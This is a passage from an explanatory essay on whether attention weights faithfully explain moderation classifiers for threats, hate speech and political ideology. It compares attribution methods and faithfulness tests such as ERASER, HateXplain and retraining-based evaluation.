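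A trained classifier could plausibly give a high attention weight to a word that counts against the threat label. If most of the training posts with "pay" were complaints about rent and wages, the word would be evidence of an ordinary post. Training favours attention weights that help the classifier label posts correctly, and evidence against a label can help as much as evidence for it.

The label could reverse without any change in the highlight. If an engineer changed the sign of every number in θ, the logit would become −0.70 and the label would become "no threat". The five attention weights would stay the same, because the classifier computes them without θ.

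Displaying the signed contributions would fix most of this, but a sign needs a reference point. The weights share a fixed total, so removing one position's weight leaves more for the others:

```
logit without position t = (logit − α_t θ·h_t) / (1 − α_t)
```

Removing the weight on "pay" raises the logit from 0.70 to 1.60 and the probability to 0.83. Removing the weight on "we" also raises the logit, to 0.72, even though "we" contributes +0.03. This happens because "we" contributes less per unit of weight than the post's average, and the other positions take over its share. "We" therefore counts for a threat if judged by its contribution, but against one if judged by the effect of removing its weight. A designer who coloured the word would have to tell reviewers which measure the colour refers to.

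With more than two labels, whether a word counts for or against a label depends on which other label it is compared with. A model that chooses between liberal, conservative and extremist has a separate θ for each label. Per unit of attention weight, the hidden state at "border" might add 0.2 to the liberal logit, 0.8 to the conservative one and 1.1 to the extremist one. With the same attention weight, the word then favours conservative over liberal and extremist over conservative.

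### How often the darkest word has the wrong direction

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens in trained models. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who pre-trained a model on political news.) Their test removes the feature with the largest score, ignoring its sign, and records what happens to the probability of the label the model had chosen:

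```
ΔC         = original probability − probability after the removal
violation:   the feature's score and ΔC have opposite signs
```

Attention weights are always positive, so their violation rate is the share of inputs for which removing the top-weighted feature makes the model more confident. The invented post would count as a violation.

Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods across six tasks, from classifying reviews to answering questions about images. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token. In LSTMs, CNNs and similar models with an attention layer, the top attention weight had the wrong direction in 30.9% of cases, compared with 42.5% for random scores. In transformers the figures were 45.4% and 46.8%, so attention was hardly better than random scores.

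The transformer result may not carry over to moderation. Both transformers answered questions about images, so their features included image regions as well as words, and there were thousands of possible answers. The 30.9% average is closer to the case of a threat classifier, although it also includes two image models.

The test also counts any rise in confidence, however small. In a classifier where attention barely matters, many violations could be changes in the third decimal place, and getting their direction wrong would matter little to a reviewer. A count of the large violations would have been useful. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness of every deletion test, which is that a text with a word missing may be unlike anything in the training data.

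They then multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In the recurrent classifier, the gradient of the logit with respect to α_t is θ · h_t, so the product is the contribution in the last column of the table above. They also tried multiplying by only the gradient's sign or only its size. The table gives the percentage of violations.

| Score | Business reviews | News articles | Questions about images |
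|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Weight × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Liu and colleagues stress the sign of the gradient, and adding it removes a good share of the violations. But the size of the gradient helps as much or more, even though a score built from it is never negative. In the invented post, for example, adding only the sign leaves "pay" as the top word but correctly counts it against the label, while adding only the size makes "them" the top word, which does support the label. So some of the errors come from getting a word's direction wrong, and others come from picking a word that has little effect.

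Multiplying the weight by the length of the value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, lowered the violation rate only modestly, from 30.9% to 24.4% in the simpler models and from 45.4% to 42.3% in the transformers. Like the weight, the length is never negative, so their product cannot show whether a word counts for or against a label. Attention rollout, with a violation rate of 43.4%, was also little better than random scores.

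Even a signed score can be wrong about whether a word counts for or against a label. For the transformers, multiplying each input by its gradient gave the wrong direction in 50.1% of cases, slightly worse than random. The best method for these models combined attention and gradients across all layers, and it was still wrong in 21.2% of cases. When Liu and colleagues added more non-linear layers to the simpler models, almost every method gave the wrong direction more often.

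Developers who ran the older tests could have missed the problem, because those tests measure how much a word matters but ignore whether it counts for or against a label. Liu and colleagues found that inputs with and without violations scored nearly the same on four standard measures. In the inputs with violations, lower-ranked features often had the right direction, so a measure that pools many words can hide a mistake in the most heavily highlighted one.

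One example is a business review that praises the "good service" but also contains the words "horrible garbage". The model rated it negative. Attention gave both phrases positive weights, so highlighting them would make the praise look like part of the reason for the negative rating.

### Assigning words to a political side

In classifiers of ideological orientation, readers usually decide for themselves which label a highlighted word supports. For example, *Cross-Partisan Discussions on YouTube* (2021) describes a model that estimates the probability that a user is conservative from their comments, using one attention layer over words and another over comments. It treats users at or below 0.05 as liberal and those at or above 0.95 as conservative, and it was correct for 94% of the first group and 97% of the second. In the comments of one user predicted to be liberal, the highlighted words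 included "joebiden2020", "trumpvirus", "privilege", "worst" and "nightmare". The paper concludes that the model "can select words with correct political leaning".

The first two hashtags have an obvious leaning, but readers can tell that from the words, without the attention weights. "Worst" and "nightmare" have no leaning of their own, and look liberal here because the model had already labelled the user liberal. The display would have looked the same if "nightmare" had counted slightly towards conservative and the hashtags had outweighed it.

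The same problem affects lists of words for a whole class. The list for one class in *A New Korean Text Classification Benchmark for Recognizing the Political Intents* includes "war", "fake" and the name of Moon Jae-in, a former president. Supporters and opponents both write about a president, so his name could count for that class, against it, or either depending on the sentence. Rajamohan and colleagues treat darker words as larger contributions but don't say whether each word counted for or against the label.

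A developer can design a model to show whether each word counts for or against a label. In *Detecting Political Biases of Named Entities and Hashtags on Twitter* (2022), each token has an attention weight and a polarity score, which is negative for liberal and positive for conservative. The tweet's score is the average of the polarities, weighted by attention. A hashtag with a weight of 0.60 and a polarity of −0.5 would add −0.30 to the tweet's score, moving it towards liberal. Some threat classifiers also use signed word weights.

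This is the right kind of display because it shows both factors of each term, the weight and the polarity. But the paper concludes that the weights and polarities in its examples "appear to be reasonable", which is again a judgement of plausibility. A polarity that the model does use can also be wrong about politics if the model learned from poor labels.

### Labels inherited from a forum

Some subreddits, the separate communities that make up Reddit, have a declared political side. In *Classifying the Ideological Orientation of User-Submitted Texts in Social Media*, Ravi, Vela and Ewetz (2022) labeled articles by the subreddit where they were shared, so nobody had to judge the articles' politics. Articles shared on r/Liberal counted as liberal and those shared on r/Conservative as conservative.

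*RICo* (Vela and Ravi, 2024) added a third label, "restricted", for articles shared in subreddits that were private, restricted or banned. On this larger dataset, an SVM scored highest, with a weighted F1 of 79.1 out of 100, ahead of RoBERTa at 75.2. (Weighted F1 averages the labels' scores according to how common each label is.) RoBERTa normally reads only the first few hundred words of a text, but this probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because Longformer, a transformer made for long documents, reached only 76.47.

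These results give little reason to use attention to find politically telling words. The best model had no attention weights, and highlighting words by RoBERTa's attention would have described a weaker model. If the SVM is linear, it already has a signed coefficient for each word. According to its abstract, *RICo* studies "keyword relevance" in how articles are labeled, but the abstract doesn't mention attention.

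With labels of this kind, a model may also score well by recognising websites. If r/Conservative users often share articles from one site, a model could identify that site from its text, for instance from a standard line at the end of every article. A signed attribution method could then correctly report that "subscribe" pushed an article towards the conservative label, even though the word only helps identify the site and has no political meaning.

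For the first dataset in *Comprehensive dataset of user-submitted articles with ideological and extreme bias from Reddit* (Ravi and Vela, 2024), a graduate student annotated 4,000 texts, but only to decide whether each was a genuine article rather than, say, an error page or a copyright notice. Nobody checked whether the articles labelled liberal were in fact liberal. This method takes little work and captures what each community chose to share, which was the stated aim. However, people also share articles to mock them, and two opposing communities can share the same article.

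Suppose a faithful method finds that "border" raises the conservative logit. A developer could conclude that the word moved this model's estimate of where someone had shared the article, but not that it shapes the article's ideological orientation. Replacing "border" might change the estimate, but it wouldn't change where anyone had shared the article, or necessarily what its author believed.

The liberal label also changed meaning between the two datasets. In the first, r/Liberal defined what counted as liberal. In the second, Ravi and Vela moved r/Liberal to a holdout set for communities without a clearly defined ideology, and drew the liberal label from r/democrats, r/neoliberal, r/occupywallstreet, r/socialism and two others. A word that pushed the first model towards "liberal" could therefore push the second away from it, even if the way liberals write had not changed.

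The restricted label needs even more care. Vela and Ravi connect it with violence, but an article receives it because of a subreddit's status. The 16 subreddits range from r/nazi to r/tea_party, and r/The_Donald alone supplied 148,465 of the 225,083 articles, or about 66%. Words that push an article towards "restricted" therefore probably come largely from news that supporters of Donald Trump shared. The labels don't justify a moderation team treating those words as signs of extremism. Vela and Ravi also caution that their data does not represent liberals and conservatives in general, partly because Reddit's users are unusual in age, gender and education.

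Labels inherited from news outlets have the same weakness. Kulkarni and colleagues found that their model performed poorly on articles about world events or entertainment that had no political content. The dataset still labels such an article left, centre or right, so some of its words will have pushed the model towards one of the three.

Testing a classifier on text from another source can help show whether a word marks a political side in general. *The Congressional Classification Challenge Domain Specificity and Partisan Intensity* compared Republican and Democratic language in the Congressional Record, on partisan media websites and on partisan wikis. Comparisons with the Congressional Record gave "surprisingly negative" results. A model can thus learn to tell the parties apart in one setting from words that predict party poorly in another.

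### Shortcuts in threat data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but isn't what the label is meant to capture. The website an article came from could be one. Threat and extremism datasets are especially prone to shortcuts because the posts of interest are rare. Researchers seldom find enough of them in a random sample, so they search for keywords or go to forums where such posts are common. Salah and colleagues, for example, trained their extremism model on tweets collected by keyword.

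How well a search keyword predicts the label depends on which posts the search collects. If a researcher finds the extremist posts by searching for "caliphate" and takes the ordinary posts from elsewhere, the word alone is almost enough to predict the label. If the search supplies both kinds of post, the word no longer separates them, but the model learns little about extremist posts that don't contain it. An attention layer might give "caliphate" a high weight in either case.

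*Multi-Ideology, Multiclass Online Extremism Dataset, and Its Evaluation Using Machine Learning* describes an attempt to reduce this kind of bias. The dataset's developers started from 200 example posts in earlier research, half jihadist and half white supremacist, assuming that examples from several experts would balance out each expert's preferences. This probably reduces the effect of individual quirks, but it can't remove a preference that the experts share, and researchers choosing examples for a paper are likely to pick posts that are easy to recognise.

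Names of groups are the best-documented shortcut. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. Of these posts, 2,027 had the label "hate", which covered both human degradation and calls for violence. The model correctly flagged a post that called Black people backward, but it also flagged a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans, which contained the same word, "black".

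To find out which words the model relied on, Kennedy and colleagues used a signed attribution method called sampling and occlusion:

```
importance of phrase p = average of [ s(x) − s(x without p) ]
```

Here s is the model's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate". The method masks the phrase and records how far s falls. It repeats this with different neighbouring words supplied by a language model and averages the results. A positive value means the phrase tends to push towards "hate" whatever surrounds it.

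The 20 most important words included many slurs, but also "jews", "islam", "muslim", "mosques" and "mexican". The list also included "nitrous", which shares its first letters with a slur, so BERT's tokenizer may have split the two words into similar pieces.

Kennedy and colleagues then tested the model on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained such group names. They assumed that none was hate speech, apart from any hateful quotations. The model labelled only 77.8% of the articles correctly and flagged the rest as hate speech. This strongly supports the attribution scores, because the news test doesn't depend on them.

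Simply deleting 25 identity words from all the texts raised the accuracy on news to 89.8%, but the F1 on Gab posts fell from 67.9 to 63.4, because the model missed more of the real hate speech. The names do carry information when the context is right. Kennedy and colleagues got a better balance by adding a penalty during training whenever a group name had a large importance score on its own:

```
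loss = ordinary loss + α · Σ (importance of each group name)²
```

Here α is the strength of the penalty, not an attention weight. With a strong penalty, accuracy on news rose to 90.1% and F1 was 66.7. With a weaker one, they were 83.2% and 69.5. The F1 differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but the improvement on news is fairly large. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the importance ranking, while "poisoned", "infection" and "punished" moved into the top 20. "Ought" and "stayed" also moved into the top 20 and are harder to justify, so the penalty may have replaced some shortcuts with others.

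Quoted threats cause a related problem. Suppose a woman posts that a man has written "we will make them pay" on her door, and asks for help. A classifier that responds mainly to those five words may flag her post, even though she is reporting the threat. Kennedy and colleagues discuss a harder example, a Gab post that mentions criticism of Donald Trump for insulting several countries. The post quotes the insult, then endorses it in the second sentence by saying he was speaking the truth. They say their improved model still can't reason across sentences like these. A highlight on the insult would look sensible whether the writer went on to endorse it or condemn it.

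### A bad reason and a bad highlight

If "black" raised the score of the *New York Times* sentence and the display shades that word, the highlight is faithful, but the classifier relied on a bad cue. The highlight may look wrong to a reviewer, but it is useful because it reveals a fault in the model.

If the display shades "hatred" when the flag came from a group name, the highlight is unfaithful. It would probably look better, since "hatred" seems like a more reasonable word to react to, and the reviewer might approve the flag. An unfaithful highlight can also make a sound classifier look prejudiced. In a post that defends a mosque, "Muslim" might have a large attention weight and lower the hate score, while a slur elsewhere in the post raises it. A reviewer who saw "Muslim" shaded dark could wrongly conclude that the model was biased against Muslims.

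Fixing a bad reason requires better training data or a change in training, such as the penalty above, while fixing a bad highlight requires a different method of scoring the words. Attention weights alone don't show which fix is needed. When RADAR# wrongly flagged a tweet about spiritual jihad, for example, Al-Shawakfa and colleagues blamed the attention weight it gave to "jihad". But if "jihad" had been lowering the tweet's score, as "pay" does in the invented post, training the model to ignore the word would have made the false alarm worse.

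## Whether removing the highlighted words changes the verdict

A deletion test would show which way "jihad" had pushed that tweet's score. Researchers usually score such tests with two measures, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define as follows:

```
comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)
sufficiency       = p(x) − p(r alone)
```

Here x is the text, r is the set of highlighted words, and p is the probability of the label the model gave the full text. If the model relied on the highlighted words, deleting them should lower the probability, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those words should barely change the probability, so sufficiency should be close to zero. The name is confusing because a low sufficiency means that the words are sufficient. A negative comprehensiveness means that deleting the highlighted words made the model more confident in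 its original label.

A tester needs both comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores because a text may contain more evidence than the model requires. In "we will make them pay, we will burn it down", deleting either half leaves a threat behind. A highlight on one half could therefore have a comprehensiveness score of almost zero even if that half alone is enough for the label, but the sufficiency score would show that it is enough.

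### Deleting "pay"

In the invented post, removing the weight on "pay" raised the threat probability from 0.67 to 0.83. The comprehensiveness of highlighting "pay" is therefore 0.67 − 0.83 = −0.16. The table compares "pay" with "them", the word that contributed most to the logit.

| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
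| pay | 0.83 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| them | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.95 | −0.28 |

"Them" does better on both measures, although the display shades it much more lightly. But neither deletion changes the verdict, since both probabilities stay above 0.5. Deleting both "make" and "them" does change it, because the probability falls by 0.18, to 0.49. A fall from 0.99 to 0.60 would be more than twice as large but would leave the label in place. A moderation team that cares about the verdict should therefore also record whether the label changed.

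These figures assume that the other four hidden states and their attention scores stay fixed. In a real classifier, the LSTM would reprocess the shortened text, and the hidden state at "them" would no longer contain anything about "pay". Suppose this lowered θ · h_t at "them" from 3.0 to −0.5. The threat probability without "pay" would then be 0.58, and comprehensiveness would be +0.09 instead of −0.16. So setting a word's attention weight to zero, as Serrano and Smith did, can give the opposite answer to deleting the word, and only deletion tests the word itself.

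### How many words to delete

An attention layer gives every word some weight, so the tester also has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many as human annotators marked on average in the same dataset, or remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and average the results. The group, which included Jain and Wallace, tested attention in a model close to the one from the 2019 dispute, but with word vectors from BERT. The table gives the averaged comprehensiveness on five datasets, along with each dataset's average text length in tokens.

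| Task (average tokens) | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (16) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| Commonsense questions (28) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Reading comprehension (303) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Checking claims against a source (327) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Film reviews (774) | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |

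LIME has the highest score in every row. In four of the five rows, deleting the words with the most attention has hardly more effect than deleting words at random. The exception is the film reviews, where attention does clearly better than chance but still worse than gradients. This is also the only task in which the model labels a single text, as a threat classifier does.

In the film reviews, attention also agreed best with the words that people had marked, scoring 0.417 compared with 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. A reviewer would probably find the attention highlights more convincing than LIME's, even though deleting the words LIME chose changes the prediction more. DeYoung and colleagues take this as a sign that attention can be plausible without being faithful, but they also say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

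### Hate speech on Twitter and Gab

The closest evidence from social media concerns hate speech. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, using word lists from earlier research. Three paid annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority label stood. Mathew and colleagues left out the 919 posts on which all three disagreed. When the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three annotators also marked the words that justified the label. They marked between five and six tokens on average, in posts that average 23.

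Mathew and colleagues therefore treated the five highest-scoring tokens as the highlight. They compared attention with LIME on two classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer and BERT-base. In the table, token F1 measures the overlap between the chosen tokens and the annotators' words, and AUPRC measures how well a method ranks the annotators' words above the rest. Both range from 0 to 1.

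| Classifier and method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention | 0.278 | 0.001 | 0.369 | 0.643 |
| LSTM, LIME | 0.308 | −0.075 | 0.386 | 0.650 |
| BERT, attention | 0.447 | 0.057 | 0.497 | 0.778 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.436 | 0.008 | 0.468 | 0.747 |

Mathew and colleagues conclude that LIME seems more faithful than attention. The sufficiency scores support this for both classifiers, but the comprehensiveness scores support it only for the LSTM. With BERT, deleting the top attention words lowered the probability of the predicted class slightly more than deleting LIME's choices. They give no margins of error, so the difference of 0.011 is best treated as a tie. The BERT result is one of the better ones for attention, and it comes from the kind of text that moderators handle.

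The comprehensiveness score of 0.447 is hard to interpret because the paper does not report a random baseline. Deleting any five tokens from a 23-token post removes more than a fifth of it and would cause some fall in probability. The three labels also make the score harder to interpret. A post that loses a slur may move from "hateful" to "offensive" instead of "normal", and comprehensiveness counts both changes in the same way, although a moderator would treat them differently.

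Mathew and colleagues searched for posts using word lists, which probably helped both attention and LIME. Many of the posts therefore contain an explicit term, and the top three words in the annotators' rationales, two of them slurs, appear in 30% of the hateful posts. Both methods can be expected to find such words, but neither has been shown to find the decisive words in a veiled threat such as "we will make them pay", which a search for slurs would have missed.

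Some of the labels are also doubtful. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a classifier disagreed with 597 of 1,922 labels in the test sample. Two researchers reviewed these cases and considered 335 of them problematic, including posts labelled normal that contained insults against an identity group. They didn't review the other posts, so the share of bad labels among those is unknown. Comprehensiveness measures the change in the probability of the model's own prediction, so it doesn't depend directly on the annotators' labels, but the model learned from labels of the same kind.

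### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons use BERT throughout. Eggen and colleagues tested versions of BERT fine-tuned on film reviews and news articles. They masked the top 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and averaged the resulting falls in probability, including a fall of zero for the unmasked text. The attention scores in the table come from the opening marker's weights.

| Score | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | News articles |
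|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention × positive gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention again does better than random scores but worse than the best methods. Its lead over random is about 40% to 70% of SHAP's, depending on the dataset. The pattern also holds for reviews of 15 tokens or fewer, which are closer to the length of a tweet. On these, attention scores 0.132 and SHAP scores 0.216.

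Multiplying each weight by its gradient, with negative gradients set to zero, closes most of the gap and puts attention ahead of SHAP on long reviews. The weights evidently contain useful information about the verdict, but a display must use the gradient to show it. This combination also takes little computation, since it requires one ordinary run of the classifier and one backward pass, while SHAP requires many runs.

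Eggen and colleagues partly defend the plain weights. They argue that deletion measures cover only the output, whereas attention describes how tokens exchange information inside the model, for which no accepted measure exists. This defence is reasonable for someone studying the network, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has to explain why the classifier flagged a post, because that is a question about the output.

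*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) compared 13 existing methods on HateXplain posts by how well their chosen words matched the words annotators had marked. The test again used base-size BERT as the classifier and covered hateful and offensive posts that it had labelled correctly. Averaged attention from the last layer had a token F1 of 0.362, compared with 0.345 for integrated gradients, 0.293 for random choice, 0.290 for LIME and 0.276 for SHAP. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, scored highest of the 13, at 0.396.

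LIME and SHAP therefore matched human rationales no better than chance, although both did well in the deletion tests above. Both findings can be true because a faithful method also highlights the shortcuts a classifier relies on, which annotators have no reason to mark. Mihaila prefers human rationales as the standard for high-stakes uses and ran no deletion test, so these figures don't show which method explains BERT correctly.

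The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. LIME's token F1 for BERT on this dataset was 0.468 in the original paper and 0.290 in Mihaila's. Mihaila's paper highlights nine tokens instead of five and leaves out the normal posts. A developer should compare methods within one experiment, not across papers.

No attribution method is clearly best for every task. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) compared several groups of methods on three tasks and three model architectures. According to a summary in *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), gradient-based methods did best overall on a list of properties that included faithfulness. But *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) cites a study of misogyny detection, a task closer to moderation, in which SHAP and the sampling-and-occlusion method that Kennedy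 and colleagues used gave more faithful explanations than gradients did.

### The argument for using attribution methods instead

Results like these support *The elephant in the interpretability room*, which argues that researchers who show attention weights usually want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. The intended user is usually a developer, who needs a faithful answer. Attribution methods were designed to provide one, while attention only happens to produce one number per word. The paper also notes the irony of testing attention by comparing it with gradients when researchers could simply use the gradients.

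According to the paper, convenience is not a reason to prefer attention. Computing a gradient takes one line of code in common software and a single backward pass. LIME and SHAP require more computation. They typically run the classifier on thousands of altered copies of each sentence, according to Rahulamathavan and colleagues, which could be a serious burden if the classifier is a large language model.

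A developer who switches to gradients still has to choose the right kind. A plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a word, which differs from how much the word actually contributed. Two common methods aim at the contribution:

```
gradient × input       = g_i(x) · x_i
integrated gradients   = (average of g_i from b to x) · (x_i − b_i)
```

Here x_i is the vector of word i, g_i is the gradient of the output with respect to that vector, and b is a baseline input, such as a row of mask tokens or zeros. Integrated gradients averages g_i at many points on a straight line between the baseline and the real text.

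The averaging matters when the classifier is very confident. Suppose a single word raises the logit from 0 to 7, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.999. At a logit of 7, the slope of the probability curve is only about 0.001, so a plain gradient would make the word look almost irrelevant. The average slope between 0 and 7 is 0.071, and multiplying it by 7 gives 0.50, the word's whole effect on the probability.

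The argument applies less directly to moderators than to developers, and the paper acknowledges that attention may be useful for other people with other goals. But a moderator who cites a highlighted word as the reason for a suspension is making a claim about the classifier, and needs that claim to be true as much as a developer does. For that use, I see no advantage to attention that makes up for its weaker results in the deletion tests.

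Like attention weights, attribution scores for single words cannot show how words act in combination, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Some extensions of integrated gradients score pairs of words, but pairs are harder to display, and a long post has very many of them.

### When attribution methods disagree

In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely and others found only slight agreement among attribution methods, which complicates replacing attention with one of them. If a platform switched from attention to gradients and later to LIME, it could show moderators a different reason each time for the same verdict by the same model.

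Some of the disagreement is harmless, because two methods can rank the words differently and both be correct if they measure different things, such as the effect of changing a word slightly or of removing it completely. Results from integrated gradients also depend on the baseline, and those from LIME depend on which altered copies it happens to generate. The display would then need a label for the quantity it shows. The effect of removing a word seems the most natural choice for a moderator deciding whether that word led to the flag.

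Deletion tests can help to choose between methods, but they give LIME and SHAP an advantage. Both work by removing words and recording how the model's output changes, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures, so part of their lead over attention comes from the test itself. This doesn't fully explain attention's weaker results, because gradients involve no deletion and also beat attention in all five rows of the table from DeYoung and colleagues. Attention multiplied by gradients, which also deletes nothing, did as well as SHAP on short film reviews.

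The measures can also conflict with one another. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) collect ten measures of faithfulness and note that different ones often favour different explanations, with no ground truth to decide between them. They prove that a set of scores would be the best on all ten if it ordered every group of input parts by the effect of removing that group, but they assume that such scores exist. If words interact strongly, as "make them" and "pay" may do, there may be no set of single-word scores with this property. All ten measures also work by removing parts of the input or putting them back, so they share whatever is wrong with deletion.

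### Texts unlike the training data

The main problem with deletion is that it creates texts the classifier has never learned to handle. Without "pay", the invented post reads "we will make them", which is incomplete. If the threat probability changes, the cause may be the missing word or the incomplete sentence. This is the out-of-distribution problem, the subject of *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). *The elephant in the interpretability room* raises it as an objection to leave-one-out and to using deletion to evaluate other methods.

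A mask token keeps the sentence's structure, but the classifier hasn't been trained to judge partly masked posts. BERT saw many mask tokens during pre-training, but ordinary fine-tuning on labelled posts includes none. An ordinary replacement word gives more natural text. If "lunch" replaces "pay" in "We will make them pay", the classifier would presumably give the new sentence a low score. But "lunch" is itself evidence against a threat, so the change in probability wouldn't measure the effect of removing "pay" alone.

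Sufficiency is more prone to this problem than comprehensiveness because it discards most of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues kept only the top 10% of a 16-token text, one or two words remained. On those short sentence pairs, even LIME's choices had an average sufficiency of 0.389, far from the ideal of zero. Attention had 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for randomly chosen words. It is hard to know how a model's response to one or two words relates to its response to the full text.

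Deleting random words for comparison helps separate the effect of losing the highlighted words from the effect of damaging the sentence. If deleting five random words lowers the probability by 0.10 and deleting the five most darkly highlighted words lowers it by 0.45, damage to the sentence is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, random deletion often removes words like "the", which probably does less damage than removing a verb. Drawing the random words from the same parts of speech as the highlighted ones would make the test fairer.

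Deleting words may distort a classifier's scores less on social-media posts than on edited prose. People drop words and leave sentences unfinished when they post, so many of the tweets used to train a classifier are already incomplete. This is a guess about threat classifiers, and a developer could check it by deleting unimportant words from a sample of posts and measuring how much the scores change.

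### Retraining after each deletion

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) proposes a more thorough remedy, which is to mask the supposedly important words and retrain the model. The tester scores the words in every text, masks the top 10%, trains a new model on the masked texts and measures its performance. Because the new model was trained on masked texts, if it performs worse than one trained with the same number of random masks, the masked words probably carried information about the label.

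The tester then scores the remaining words with the new model, masks another 10%, and repeats this until every word is masked. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) explains that without rescoring, redundancy in the dataset would distort the result. Suppose extremist posts tend to contain both "caliphate" and "apostates", and the original classifier relies only on "caliphate". Once that word is masked, a retrained model can learn to use "apostates" and perform just as well, which would make a faithful highlight on "caliphate" look worthless. With rescoring, a good method will highlight "apostates" in the next round, and performance should fall once that word is masked too.

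All this takes a lot of computation. Removing words in steps of 10% means ten rounds of training for each method, so comparing attention, gradients, LIME and a random order takes up to 40 trained models, not counting repeats with different random seeds. Each round also requires new scores for the training texts. For the roughly 15,400 posts in the HateXplain training set, LIME with a thousand altered copies per post would require about 15 million classifier runs per round.

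Retraining also changes what the test measures. Each new model has its own weights and attention, so a fall in performance shows that a method finds words that help predict the label. A moderator wants to know which words moved the score of the platform's classifier, and the retrained models may rely on other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter's frozen weights had much the same limitation. DeYoung and colleagues avoid it by testing the existing model, but that model must then score texts unlike those it was trained on.

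*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* offers a way to avoid both problems. The developer includes masked texts when fine-tuning the classifier, so that the same model can handle both full and masked posts. The test follows the steps above without retraining, and adds a check that each masked text still resembles the model's training data. It also works on a single post, although according to the paper one post can't support statistical conclusions. A platform has to plan for this before it trains its classifier. If a classifier is already in use, as RADAR# is, its developers would have to fine-tune it again and would then be explaining the new version.

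## Whether attention can be made faithful

A developer who must retrain a classifier before testing its highlights could use the same training to improve its attention weights. Some researchers have changed the network so that the weights matter more, and others have trained the weights to match a target such as human rationales. Developers can also leave the classifier unchanged and compute a better score from its attention, or replace it with a simpler model that has no attention and whose own weights are the explanation.

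### More distinct hidden states

As the shuffling tests suggested, attention weights matter little when the hidden states are nearly alike. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this similarity and then trained classifiers to reduce it. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all:

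```
conicity = average over t of cos(h_t, h̄)        h̄ = mean hidden state
loss     = ordinary loss + λ · conicity
```

Conicity is 1 if all the hidden states point the same way. Five hidden states of equal length at right angles to one another have a conicity of 0.45, and this value falls as texts get longer, so a measured conicity has to be compared with a reference value. The LSTM's hidden states for the drug tweets had a conicity of 0.77, whereas vectors in random directions would have 0.24.

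The second line of the formula defines the "diversity LSTM", an ordinary LSTM trained with a penalty on conicity. Mohankumar and colleagues also built an "orthogonal LSTM", which removes from each new hidden state the part that points in the average direction of the earlier ones. That rule is stricter and reduced accuracy more on the drug tweets, from 87.0% to 83.2%. The table covers the diversity LSTM.

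| Texts | Conicity, ordinary → diversity | Accuracy, ordinary → diversity | Accuracy, no-context model | Weight on sufficient words, ordinary → diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug tweets | 0.77 → 0.24 | 87.02 → 87.04 | 80.60 | 0.28 → 0.76 |
| Short film reviews | 0.68 → 0.20 | 81.79 → 79.95 | 80.05 | 0.35 → 0.62 |
| Long film reviews | 0.69 → 0.08 | 89.49 → 88.54 | 88.29 | 0.47 → 0.76 |
| Business reviews | 0.53 → 0.06 | 95.60 → 95.40 | 92.85 | 0.44 → 0.57 |
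| Diabetes summaries | 0.61 → 0.08 | 92.31 → 91.99 | 85.39 | 0.74 → 0.83 |

The "sufficient words" in the last column come from a separate network trained to pick a short set of words from which the classifier could still predict the label. In the drug tweets, the ordinary LSTM put 28% of its attention weight on sufficient words that made up 23% of the text, only slightly more than an even split would give them. The diversity LSTM put 76% of its weight on sufficient words that made up 31% of the text. Shuffling its weights also changed its output much more than shuffling the ordinary LSTM's did. When Mohankumar and colleagues erased hidden states in order of attention, the diversity LSTM's label usually changed after fewer removals.

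This is good evidence that the weights came to matter more. Agreement with gradients is less clear on the tweets. The correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.80, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of scores also rose, from 0.08 to 0.12, so by this measure they agreed less.

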